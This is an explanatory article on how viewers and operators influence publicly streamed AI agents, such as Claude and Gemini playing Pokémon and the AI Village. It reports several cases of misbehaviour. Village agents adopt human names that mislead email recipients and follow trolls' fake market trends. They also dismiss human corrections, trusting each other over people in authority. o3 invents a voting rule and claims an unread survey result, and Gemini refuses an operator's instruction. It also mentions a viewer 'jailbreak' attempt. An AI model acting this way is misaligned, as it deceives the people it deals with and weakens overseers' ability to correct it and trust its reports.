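# How audiences shape AI agents that run in public

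## What is a publicly streamed AI agent, and how can its audience change it?

A publicly streamed AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal for days or weeks while people watch it, comment on it and often write to it. Examples include Claude Plays Pokémon, in which an Anthropic model plays a video game on the streaming site Twitch; the AI Village, in which several models share a chat room and each has its own computer; Truth Terminal, a model that posts on the social network X; and AI streamers, animated characters that talk with their viewers. In each case, viewers can affect what the agent does, though often not in the way they intend.

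In the spring of 2025, the AI Village's agents were raising money for charity, and one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to thank the donors by email. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, it drafted the whole message in Gmail and then made up an address to send it to. A human had to point out that the address was not real and that debugging would not help. Viewers and staff could both write in the chat room at the time, and Tekofsky does not say which of them corrected the agent. The correction counts as audience influence only if it came from a viewer.

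### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text. It takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software repeatedly lets it choose an action, carries out that action and shows it the result. This software is called the harness, and it consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that connects them. The operator is the person or team that runs the agent, edits the harness and sets the goals. The audience is everyone else who watches or follows the agent.

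Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, the charity that operates the AI Village, describes one such loop in *How the AI Village works*. The Village's server sends the model a prompt containing the operator's instructions, the agent's own notes, and recent events such as chat messages and the agent's latest actions. The model replies in a fixed format that names a tool, for example a click at certain coordinates. The server performs the click, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt.

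All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Hours of clicking would overflow it, so after every 40 actions the Village's harness prompts the agent to write down what to keep. The new note goes at the end of the agent's memory, and a fresh session begins with that memory but nothing else from the previous session. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it.

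Memory in this sense is just text. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Changing them requires fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

### One turn of the loop

An audience feedback loop is a cycle in which the agent's output changes what the audience does, which in turn changes the agent's later output. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), a study of the fans of AI streamers, records an example from the channel of Neuro-sama, an AI character. Neuro-sama was talking about its ability to remember things, including facts about its viewers. A viewer who heard this paid to post the question "What do you remember about me?" In response, the model began a new segment in which it asked viewers for their birthdays and "remembered" them, giving the audience something new to react to.

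*LiveSim* (2026), a simulation in which language models play a streamer and its viewers, expresses the same cycle in notation. The session context at step $t$, written $c_t$, contains what the streamer has recently said, notable events, and what the viewers have done. Everyone acts on $c_t$, and their words and actions become part of $c_{t+1}$, which everyone acts on next. Viewers therefore respond to each other as well as to the streamer, and one viewer's comment can lower another's trust before the next sales pitch. The streamer's persona stays fixed throughout the simulation, but what the streamer says can still change because the context changes.

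Viewers can influence an agent without creating a feedback loop. Advice that someone would have typed whatever the agent was doing may well change the agent's next action, but it isn't a response to the agent's behavior.

### Five routes of influence

The audience can reach an agent by five routes, which differ in speed and in what remains after the harness clears the context.

Viewers can change an agent most quickly by sending messages that it reads, because their words enter the model's input and can affect its next action. When a visitor to the AI Village asked for an Arkanoid game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from fundraising to making one. *Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) reports a delay of about 1.6 seconds between a comment and the first sound from an AI sales host, measured in the company's own tests on a single data-center GPU. A message stops having an effect once it leaves the agent's context,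 unless the agent has saved it to memory, which agents do inconsistently. Binksmith reports that a Village agent will sometimes stop noting in its memory that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

Changes made by the operator are slower but last longer. Visitors to the Village inspired the agents to attempt an OnlyFans page, among other things, and AI Digest introduced chat moderation earlier than planned. An attentive operator can make such a change within minutes, or may take months to decide on it. The change is made to the prompt, tools or code, so it remains when the context is cleared and lasts until somebody edits it again. A channel is operator-mediated when the audience affects the agent only through changes the operator makes.

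Audience influence that looks direct is often mediated too. In *Let's Play My Way*, Lessel, Mauderer and colleagues (2017) reviewed about 24 hours of a German role-playing show that promoted itself as highly interactive. The show held 24 polls, with an average of 9,533 votes each, but the game master, the players or the staff moderated every form of participation at some point. The researchers also count view numbers as indirect influence, since a streamer can compare them when choosing the next game.

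Audiences also give agents money, followers and other resources. In 2025, the Village's agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, and *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) names the humans watching them as the main source of donations. Resources build up over hours or weeks, and they last because a donation total or a follower count exists outside the model. But an agent that has forgotten its Twitter account can't use its followers there. Resources matter more when the agent can use them itself, as with the funds patrons sent to Truth Terminal.

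People can also select outputs that later serve as training data. To build the sales host Ottilie, Chen fine-tuned an existing model on 1,475 examples. Half started from real viewer comments on Chinese beauty broadcasts, and half from synthetic comments in the same style. Three annotators checked each example, and it was kept only if they all agreed on the label for the viewer's intent and their average rating for naturalness was above 4.5 out of 5. Training in this way takes weeks or months, and its effect outlasts any context because it is in the weights. Ottilie is only a partial example, because the comments did not come from its own viewers, and annotators rather than viewers did the selecting. The company later put Ottilie on Twitch using the same fine-tuned model without retraining, so the Twitch audience's messages had not changed the weights.

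The last route is help or obstruction in the outside world. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, 23 people came to an event that the Village's agents organized in San Francisco. Reddit, however, suspended the agent o1's account for being a bot before o1 had earned enough standing to post its appeals. Operators can also arrange outside help. For a 2026 event, AI Digest gave the agents an experienced human organizer who was allowed to push back on their proposals. A suspension takes effect at once and an event takes weeks to fill, but clearing the agents' context undoes the effects of neither. This route is the hardest to credit to an audience because the people involved may not be viewers.

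### Attention, suggestion and reward

Attention means who is watching, suggestion means what viewers say, and reward means what they give. The six actions viewers can take in *LiveSim* illustrate the differences. Comments and private messages carry suggestions, gifts and likes are rewards, and following or joining a group is partly a reward and partly a promise to watch later.

A single act can combine words and money, as the paid question to Neuro-sama did, and nobody can tell from that exchange alone which of the two produced the birthday segment. Payment doesn't always come with a request. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* separates "proactive" paid messages, which try to steer the stream, from "reactive" ones, such as a paid good-luck wish to a streamer who was anxious about a tournament.

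Reward has a different meaning here than in reinforcement learning, a training method that uses a numerical reward to adjust a model's weights. A gift does not change the model by itself, but it can change the agent's behavior if the harness reports it in the prompt, if the operator reacts to it, if it pays for something the agent can use, or if someone later treats it as a sign of which outputs to train on.

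Attention affects the agent even less directly. If the harness never reports the number of viewers, the agent can't respond to it, although a larger crowd may send more messages and money or encourage the operator to keep the project going. In *Audience and Streamer Participation at Scale on Twitch*, Flores-Saviaga, Hammer and colleagues (2019) note that the site promotes streams that already have large audiences and that its financial model favors streamers whose viewers take part. For human streamers, attention and reward therefore reinforce each other. The size of the crowd also affects what viewers write. Across more than 12 million chat messages, messages were longest, averaging six words, in channels with no more than about six viewers.

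### When the crowd is the controller: Twitch Plays Pokémon

In all the cases so far, a model reads the audience's messages and chooses how to act, so it can ignore them. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, which began on February 12, 2014, viewers controlled the game directly. An anonymous developer streamed *Pokémon Red* and let the chat play it, with no AI or separate human player who could ignore their suggestions.

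A bot read the chat, picked out the words for the console's buttons (up, down, left, right, a, b and start) and passed them to the game in the order they came. The game could perform only one action at a time, and commands that arrived during a movement had no effect. The video also lagged, so players chose commands based on where the character had been several seconds earlier. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2019) puts the delay at 20 to 30 seconds, and McGee's *Theology, Politics and Emergent Interactive Narrative* (2014) puts it at 20 to 40.

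The crowd finished the game on March 1, after 16 days, 7 hours and 45 minutes, while a single player needs about 26 hours. Twitch's *TPP Victory! The Thundershock Heard Around the World* (2014) reports 1,165,140 participants and more than 122 million commands. Guinness World Records' *Most users to input a command to play a live streamed videogame* gives the same number of participants. Twitch lists the peak of 121,000 as viewers, though later accounts sometimes describe it as the number of people playing at once.

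At first the game executed every command it could, a system that players came to call anarchy. On the sixth day, when the crowd had been stuck on a puzzle for almost 24 hours, the developer introduced a vote in which the bot counted the commands sent over a short window and executed only the most popular. Players protested by sending "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly. Within three minutes, the rate of these messages rose from 4 a minute to over 300. The game stalled for more than eight minutes, and the developer removed the vote. About two hours later, the developer restored it as an option called democracy. Players could now type "democracy" or "anarchy" to choose the system, as well as sending button commands. The game switched to democracy when that option's share of the votes passed 75% (later 80%) and switched back when it fell below 25% (later 50%). The 2019 analysis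 gives the window for counting commands as ten seconds at the start and five soon after, while McGee, who was writing while the game was still going on, gives 20. The 2019 figures are probably right, since that analysis reconstructs the change minute by minute from the command record.

A minority has much more power under anarchy than in a vote. Under anarchy, each button press is roughly a random draw from the incoming commands. Suppose the character must take ten steps to the right along a ledge, and a single "down" means starting over. If 5% of the commands are "down" and the rest are "right", the chance of getting across is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If 15% are "down", it is about 20%. In a vote, neither minority would get a single press as long as everyone else voted "right".

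The real crowd reached such a ledge on the third day, before voting existed, and needed over 15 hours for a walk that takes less than two minutes. Troublemakers were only part of the reason. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* simulates 100 players with a 25-second delay. When all of them send the best command for the position they see, their commands arrive too late, and the character falls into a loop and never gets out. If 1% press buttons at random, it escapes after almost 3,000 hours on average, and it escapes fastest when about 40% do.

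Commands can also be combined under other rules. Lessel and colleagues had eight people play the same game in a laboratory and let them switch between up to seven rules. The group spent 1,028 seconds under a rule that gave more weight to players whom the others had up-voted, and only 145 seconds under the equivalent of anarchy. However, the behavior of eight cooperative people is a poor guide to how a crowd of a million that includes trolls would behave.

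In the original event, nearly 400,000 people voted on the mode. 54% voted only for democracy and 28% only for anarchy, yet most of the remaining game ran under anarchy. The voting record suggests that this happened because democracy's supporters stopped voting whenever they won and went back to sending button commands, while the smaller group of anarchy supporters kept voting and moved the meter back toward anarchy. Democracy lasted longer in the safari zone, an area with a limited number of steps, after its supporters learned to keep voting once they had won.

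## How did viewers influence the agents that played Pokémon on Twitch?

Viewers of the Pokémon streams often noticed what was going wrong long before the agent did, but no published account seems to link a change in Claude's play to a particular viewer's remark. The developers who ran the streams watched the same screen as the viewers and decided for themselves what to edit. The clearest case of chat messages entering a Pokémon-playing model's prompt is a small 2024 trial, which took place before the well-known streams began.

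### What Claude receives on each turn

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, began Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in 2024 and put it on Twitch in early 2025 using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He explains in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. The game was *Pokémon Red*, in which the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and collects eight badges before a final series of battles. Anthropic had not trained Claude to play it, though Claude knew some facts about it, such as the names of the gym leaders who award the badges.

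The blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes the loop in the early version of the stream:

1. The harness puts together a prompt from the operator's instructions, descriptions of the tools, Claude's notes, a summary of earlier play, and the recent actions with their results.
2. Claude reasons in writing and then picks a tool. One tool edits the notes, another presses buttons, and a third walks the character to a spot that is visible on the screen.
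3. The harness carries out the action and takes a screenshot, with an overlay that marks where the character can walk.
4. The harness also reads the game's memory and reports the character's exact location, money, badges, items and the health of each Pokémon. Claude often misreads the screen, and this gives it something to check against.
5. The result goes into the history, and the loop starts again.

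When the history grew too long, Claude wrote a summary and the harness deleted the rest. A second model then read Claude's notes and pointed out mistakes. Engadget describes Claude writing a paragraph of reasoning and then pressing a single button, but Claude could also send a sequence of presses. It received no pictures during a sequence, so it couldn't see the character walk into a tree.

Claude probably could not read the Twitch chat, though neither Hershey nor Anthropic seems to have said publicly whether it could. The blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon* lists the parts of Claude's prompt, and chat messages are not among them. BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* quotes the developer describing Claude as playing "entirely on its own". This evidence is not conclusive, because the blog post is an outsider's account of a harness that later changed, and the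 developer was contrasting Claude with bots that follow fixed rules.

The channel's operator did read the chat. In May 2025, a viewer asked there whether the new model, Claude Opus 4, had a different personality from earlier ones. The channel's account replied that Opus 4 was better at keeping track of things and so got more distressed when it couldn't solve something, which meant the operator had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong. Viewers could therefore reach the person who edited the prompts, though in this exchange the operator described an adjustment he already had in mind.

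### Mt. Moon, Bill and the people watching

The first public run was little more than a test. In the second, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave with a few levels. It then earned a second badge but got stuck because it didn't realize it had to talk to a character called Bill. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes it walking in circles, going into the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken. The run ended at 35,000 actions, each a full round of reasoning followed by an input.

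The third run began with a new memory system that let Claude edit and archive short-term and long-term text files. Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon again and, after about 25 hours, left by losing a battle, which sends the player back to the last place where the team was healed. According to Engadget, Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to escape. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* records only that it lost a battle. Both report that Claude then found itself outside the cave, concluded that it had made it through, and deleted all its notes on the route.

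About a thousand people were in the chat during the early days, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is playing Pokémon on Twitch*. Some became impatient when Claude kept talking to the wrong character, and a more experienced viewer told them to "chill", because Claude had gone in and out of the same laboratory about ten times before working out how to continue. Viewers cheered, wrote a song about the runs, and liked to guess whether Claude would read its notes and which part.

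Some viewers diagnosed the agent's problems in detail. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes at length one regular viewer who thought that the new memory files had helped with navigation and that the remaining trouble was planning. In this viewer's account, Claude couldn't train its team while also moving forward, and it tended to declare a goal complete and throw away the relevant files. The viewer guessed that guidance from a person about once an hour would have taken Claude ten times further, but nobody tested this on the stream. Hershey had already changed the memory system when the viewer assessed it, so the diagnosis can't have been the reason for that change.

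Other viewers tracked step counts on Reddit and plotted how quickly each model reached each part of the game. One regularly posted progress and impressions for forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, and later accepted some of the blame for a community forecast that had overestimated Claude's speed. That viewer seems to have influenced other people's expectations but not the agent.

### Viewers ask for help and Claude continues

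Pleas from the chat were unlikely to get Claude help quickly, because Hershey, as he told Engadget, wanted to give the model as little preparation or guidance as possible. A programmed route would have let Claude finish the game easily, but it would have tested only whether Claude could follow instructions.

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reports that viewers of the Claude Opus 4.5 run, which began in late 2025, routinely declared it doomed and asked the developer to intervene, only for Claude to stumble on the solution eventually. This happened in Silph Co., an office building with many floors, which Claude reached after about 29,000 steps and where it spent just over 50,000 more. It needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it believed that items on the ground were worthless and often mistook this one for a person. It finally picked up the card on one of its many trips,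 for no apparent reason. A mansion later in the game took another 112,000 steps.

Claude then reached Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player has to push boulders onto switches. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a 2026 account by people who had followed the streams closely, Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the cave in about 30,000 steps and was then stuck for months. Some viewers of that run thought it could see the switches but dismissed them as decoration. Before the Opus 4.7 run, Hershey added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots as visual notes.

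The zoom tool is the closest the Claude record comes to viewers spotting a failure and the operator fixing it. But Hershey could also see Claude pushing boulders around for months, and may have noticed the problem without viewers' help. The account's explanation that the tool was a response to earlier models' trouble with the switches is an inference, and the account includes no request from a viewer. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. Crediting the audience would require a dated suggestion and some sign that Hershey acted on it.

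Most of the known changes to Claude's harness came with a new model and a fresh start. For Opus 4, Hershey replaced the collection of memory files with a single file. For Opus 4.5, he removed several tailored prompts, but he also changed how the harness labels the floor tiles that send the character sliding and made it wait for the sliding to stop before taking a screenshot. These last two changes made it easier to get through a maze where earlier models had been stuck for a long time, so they partly explain Opus 4.5's success there.

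### Gemini's harness changed while Gemini was playing

Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started Gemini Plays Pokémon on March 28, 2025, after seeing Claude's stream. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, which is almost the same as *Red*. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the goal of this first run as developing the harness live on stream and changing it as difficulties came up.

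Gemini received more help than Claude. Its harness turned the game's memory into a text map that grew as the character explored. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticized the first one's play. On April 14, Zhang added a pathfinder, another copy of Gemini instructed to reason through a route step by step. Gemini then solved a maze that had delayed it. Near the end, Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road but was making slow progress on the others, so Zhang added another copy to specialize in them.

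Zhang used the channel's information page to answer accusations of cheating. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reproduces his explanation that the interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and that he gave no walkthroughs or direct instructions for particular challenges. He wrote that the only thing that came close was telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice, because of a bug in the original game. But the same article reports that he tried ordering Gemini to stay on one floor of the maze and solve it, and that Gemini refused and left the floor. So even an operator's instruction placed directly in the agent's input didn't always change what it did.

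Zhang's viewers also spotted failures. *Gemini 2.5* describes episodes of "panic", in which the model kept repeating that it had to heal its team or escape, and its reasoning got worse. This happened often enough that members of the Twitch chat noticed when it was going on. People who watch for hundreds of hours can recognize a pattern that a short test might miss. But this isn't evidence that the chat changed Gemini's behavior, and the report doesn't list chat messages among the inputs Gemini received.

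Criticism from outside may have had more effect on Zhang's later runs. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that, after people objected to the elaborate harness, Gemini Plays Pokémon completed the game with progressively weaker ones. In early 2026, it finished *Blue* with a harness comparable to Claude's, without the text map, the ready-made pathfinder or the boulder specialist, though Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs. This is the most likely case in the Pokémon record of an audience changing an agent's conditions, but it is unconfirmed, because the account gives the order of events and no statement from Zhang about his reasons. He had also planned from early on to start a new run once the harness was stable.

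### What an edit during a run does to the evidence

Gemini finished its first run on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. The second began on May 22 with the finished harness, which Zhang did not change after that, and took half as long, 406.5 hours. It also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there was only one run with each setup, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the harness. The improvement is larger when measured in actions, which fell by almost two-thirds, from about 106,500 to about 36,800, because each action took longer on average in the second run.

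Problems also arise within the first run. Suppose the game has stages $1, \dots, n$, and write $t_k$ for the time that stage $k$ takes. With a fixed harness $H$, the total is

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k(M, H),$$

where $M$ is the model. In Gemini's first run, the total was closer to

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k(M, H_k),$$

with a different harness $H_k$ for different parts of the game. No single agent ever played that whole game. The pathfinder wasn't available for the early caves, and nobody could know from this run whether the final harness would get through them. After its victory, Gemini kept playing and got lost in Mt. Moon again. One viewer's explanation was that the map no longer had any unexplored areas to draw it in the right direction. The second run was necessary to show that the final harness could finish the game from the beginning.

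The timing of the edits creates another difficulty, because operators step in when an agent is stuck. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a puzzle in any given hour, however long it has already been trying. After 100 hours without success, the operator changes the prompt in a way that makes no difference at all. The chance that the agent solves the puzzle within the next day is still

$$1 - 0.98^{24} \approx 0.38.$$

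So more than a third of the time, a useless edit would be followed by success within a day and would seem to have worked. A viewer who had suggested the edit would get the credit. This could have happened with Opus 4.5's escape from Silph Co. If Hershey had given in to the chat the day before Claude picked up the card, everyone would probably have concluded that his help had saved the run.

Zhang's edits may still have helped. Gemini solved the maze with the pathfinder after failing without it, and the tool did the kind of work that Gemini had been doing badly. Measuring how much it helped would require saving the game before the maze and playing on from there many times, with and without the pathfinder. Complete runs were too slow and expensive for such comparisons. In April 2025, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs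 and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models.

Changes between runs can distort comparisons between models. Opus 4.7 was allowed to press more buttons in a single turn than its predecessors, which lowered its step count. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suspected that it needed more button presses than Opus 4.6. Another thought that being able to press the same button several times during battles and menus helped more than the zoom tool did. Hershey had also removed some help, including the second model that used to criticize Claude's play. Differences in step count therefore reflect both the models and the help added or removed between runs.

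### When the chat did prompt Claude

In *Can Claude Play Pokemon?*, Obayomi (2024), an Amazon employee, put viewers' messages directly into the model's input. Obayomi first let Claude 3 play *Pokémon Red* alone. The program sent Claude a picture of the screen, and Claude replied with the buttons to press. Claude played very badly. It got stuck in loops and struggled to get past Professor Oak's laboratory, early in the game. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem, and other companies' models had similar trouble.

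Obayomi then took inspiration from Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which the chat controlled the game directly. A bot read messages from a Twitch channel and added them to Claude's prompt. Claude summarized what people wanted, chose the moves and could comment on the chat's suggestions. Obayomi reports that the results were "significantly better than the autonomous attempts".

There is little other evidence. Obayomi doesn't say how many attempts there were, how long they lasted, how far Claude got in either condition or how many people were typing, and doesn't use "significantly" in the statistical sense. The person who built the system also judged the result, in a post that promotes Amazon's AI products. The two conditions may also have differed in other ways, such as the prompt or the starting point.

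Even if the improvement was real, it's unclear what Claude contributed. People could see the screen and understand where the walls were, which Claude couldn't do. If they typed "down" and Claude pressed "down", the crowd was playing the game and Claude was relaying its commands. A better trial would have included a third condition in which a simple program, with no language model, carried out the most common command. If Claude did better than that program, for instance by ignoring trolls or combining several partial suggestions into a plan, that would be some evidence that combining the model with the crowd was useful. The trial does make it plausible that a direct channel from viewers can help a model that is very bad at a task, since almost any sensible instruction from a person would be an improvement. Obayomi offered to set up a full stream if there was enough interest.

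### Faster models and fewer chances to intervene

Language models had completed several Pokémon games by mid-2026. OpenAI's models had their own streams and harnesses, and one of them, o3, became the second language model to finish a Pokémon game. Claude Opus 4.7 finally completed *Red* in May 2026.

| Agent | Game | Time | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | 813 hours | Edited during the run |
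| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | 406.5 hours | Fixed, with a text map and specialist helpers |
| o3 | *Red* | About 388 hours | Custom, with a lot of help |
| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | 108 hours | Fairly light |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | 325 hours | Light |
| GPT-5.5 | *FireRed* | About an hour longer than Claude Fable 5 | Heavy |
| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | Just over 50 hours | Screen images only |

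The games and harnesses differ, so the table isn't a ranking. *Crystal* is longer and more complex than *Red*, while *FireRed* is a remake of *Red* that takes an average person about 30 hours. Luck also plays a part. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away an item that would have let it dig out of caves. Earlier Claude models had dug out when they were confused, which reset the puzzles they were solving.

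Fable's result is the most striking, but its audience had little chance to affect it. Anthropic announced the run after it had finished and released short, edited videos, one of which it soon took down. It has not provided a full stream. It's also uncertain how much the model was working out from the screen. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes running the model on the same game and reading its reasoning. 141 turns before the game gave it the relevant item, the model had written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. It seemed to remember much of the game from its training data.

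Viewers could still have influenced the agents indirectly. Viewers and developers have published maps, step counts, transcripts and long discussions of what earlier agents got wrong. Some followers suspect that Fable's training data included earlier runs, though there isn't enough information to tell. Ordinary walkthroughs, which people had been writing for decades before these streams, would explain most of what the replication found.

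Better models probably leave viewers less to influence in the game itself. An agent that finishes in 50 hours gives viewers far less time to notice failures, complain and persuade the operator to step in. A harness that supplies only screen images also has fewer parts to edit. Advice is less useful to a model that already knows where to go than it was to Claude 3, which had trouble getting past Professor Oak's laboratory.

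But this applies only to suggestions about how to win. People can also influence which game the agent plays, how much help it gets and what counts as a fair victory, and by 2026 much of the argument around these streams had moved to those matters. Skill at a game also doesn't make a model less likely to follow a suggestion to do something else. The Pokémon streams provide no test of this, since as far as anyone can tell their viewers couldn't write to the agents. Visitors to the AI Village could write to the agents there, whose goals were much less clearly defined than finishing a game.

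## What changed in the AI Village when viewers could, and then could not, message the agents?

For roughly its first three months, the AI Village let anyone watching write in the agents' chat room, and the agents tended to do as people asked. Viewers got them unstuck, talked them into playing games, and persuaded one of them to design a T-shirt based on a market trend that didn't exist. AI Digest then closed the chat to viewers in the middle of a contest, which ended both the trolling and the useful corrections. A second fundraiser the next year, with no viewers in the chat, raised about a quarter as much as the first. Too much else had changed by then to say how much of the drop came from closing the chat.

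### How a viewer's message reached an agent

The AI Village began on April 2, 2025, with four agents running for about two hours every weekday. AI Digest gives the agents a goal by posting it in the chat. Early goals lasted for weeks, but Binksmith now usually sets a new one every Monday.

While the chat was open, messages that viewers typed on the website entered each agent's prompt alongside the agents' own messages. The chat did not mark which messages came from staff, but Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2025 that the agents had remembered that he and his colleague Zak could fix things for them. An agent without such a note in its memory would have seen little difference between a stranger's request and an instruction from the operator.

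Agents remembered a viewer's message for longer if they saved it to memory. At the time of the interview, they could do this after each chat message they sent or each session on the computer, instead of about every 40 actions as they do now. AI Digest also announced the goal only once, and the agents had to keep it in their notes for a month, whereas the current harness repeats it in every prompt. So when viewers asked for a game in April 2025, the agents had a weaker reminder of their goal than later agents had.

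Most of the exact dates below come from the timeline on AI Digest's website, where Claude models write the summaries. AI Digest warns that the summaries may contain errors, and some do. For example, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to list any products in that summer's contest, although it had four orders in the operator's final count. Staff members' messages and blog posts are better evidence where they disagree with the summaries.

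### Corrections and practical help

The invented email address in the first fundraiser was typical of the agents' problems in 2025. They would misread a web page or click in the wrong place, blame the software and try again, while viewers could often see the mistake.

On June 11, 2025, the agents were trying to share a sign-up form, and o3 kept posting links that didn't work. Viewers eventually taught the agents to paste a link instead of typing it from memory. On June 30, Claude Opus 4 had spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that didn't seem to work when a viewer called paleink pointed out that its store name was too long. Opus then opened the store, published a product and reported its first sale the same day. This is one of the clearest cases of a viewer helping an agent, because the hint was specific and Opus got past the obstacle after receiving it.

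Viewers also did things that the agents couldn't or wouldn't do. The Claude models hesitated to tick a box saying they were not robots, and most of the agents failed to pick out traffic lights in a grid of pictures, so viewers solved these tests for them. When the agents wanted to call a library about a room, a viewer offered to do it, then noticed that the agents could book the room online.

Some advice was more doubtful. While the agents were looking for a venue, a viewer suggested that nobody was answering their emails because the signature "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" made them look like spam. The agents gave themselves human names. o3 became Olivia Zhao, and the other agents started calling it Olivia in the chat. The viewer may have meant well, but the suggestion encouraged the agents to mislead the people they were writing to, and the agents never secured an indoor venue.

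Viewers had much less success in correcting a false belief once several agents shared it. In early June, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and all four agents spent days trying to recover the contents. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) records several viewers telling them there was no list, while o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. On June 13, Binksmith told the agents that they hadn't lost any responses to their sign-up form either. He thought one of them had made up the loss and the others had copied it into their memories. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the agents wasted more than eight hours on the contact list.

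The store name was probably different because Opus could try a shorter name and see the result. No single action would have shown the agents that a list had never existed, and they kept reading in their own notes, and hearing from other agents, that it had. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes what may be the same incident, in which the agents took the humans' correction as an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. An agent later described it in a history of the Village as the moment when the agents chose to trust each other over people in authority. The correction had a lasting effect, but close to the opposite of the one the humans intended.

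### Wordle, Warsaw and the squirrel market

The first distraction came on the first day. About 20 minutes after the agents started comparing charities, a viewer called PracticalSlug asked o1 to play the word game Wordle, and o1 guessed "CRADH". Over the following weeks, the agents planned a four-day trip to Warsaw for one visitor and, according to AI Digest, wrote mathematics exercises in Spanish for another visitor's daughter. Before it left the Village on April 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent some time exploring the connection between Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and the video game maker EA Sports, although the two share only their initials.

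AI Digest has not published a count of the hours the agents spent on viewers' requests, so these stories don't establish that viewers were the main reason the agents strayed from their goals. Tekofsky thought the agents "mostly stayed on target" and reports that they also lost much of their time to documents and progress trackers, until the staff urged them to do something else. Viewers clearly added distractions, but the agents' habit of making documents continued after the chat closed, when o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets.

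The best-known trolling happened on June 27, 2025, the day after AI Digest told each agent to open its own merchandise store and maximize its profit. Viewers with names such as BearSquirrel and SEC Squirrel claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that the president had subsidized Japanese bears by 35%, and that goldfish had risen 9,872%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recounts in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that it dropped its plan for a picture of a neural network opening like a flower and switched to a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. It ignored the claim about goldfish because it had already settled on bears.

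The human editors corrected several of Gemini's claims about software bugs, but they confirm its account of the bear shirt. They add that Gemini was the only agent to sell merchandise based on the fake trends, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had designed a squirrel shirt. Gemini uploaded its bear shirt with five days of the contest left, about two weeks after the trolls had posted and after AI Digest had shut viewers out of the chat. The trolls therefore still influenced Gemini after they could no longer message it. They probably weren't the reason Gemini lost the contest, since it lost far more time to its own misclicks.

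A viewer also suggested that Claude Opus 4 adopt a "dark overlord" persona. Opus filled the chat with villainous boasts for days and stopped only after Binksmith asked it to.

### Attempts to take over

In the weeks before the park event, some viewers posted material about liberating AI consciousness, and the agents spent hours on it. During a holiday between goals that began on June 19, a user promoted an esoteric productivity framework to them. AI Digest's timeline entry *Holiday* describes the agents as having narrowly escaped a "jailbreak", which usually means getting a model to abandon its rules. "Narrowly" is a Claude model's judgment in a short summary, and readers can learn little from it about what the user wanted the agents to do or how many of them had started to go along with the user.

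There is better evidence that people outside the agent team changed how it organized itself. o3 had appointed itself "ops lead" and was giving the other agents orders. Viewers suggested an election. Claude Opus 4 voted for a new leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3, and Gemini missed the vote because of technical trouble. o3 then cited a nonexistent rule that a missing vote counted in favor of the current leader. The agents next surveyed the people who had attended their event, and o3 claimed to have won that too, without reading the responses. Sonnet checked and found that the respondents preferred a rotating leadership, which the agents adopted. Binksmith was unsure whether o3 had cheated deliberately or just made up something that sounded businesslike.

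### Twenty-three people in a park

The event was the agents' second goal, and the audience helped choose it. The agents wanted to write a story. After the staff hinted that this was rather easy for language models, the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, they spent 26 days looking for a venue but emailed venues only eight times in total. The staff eventually told them to pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

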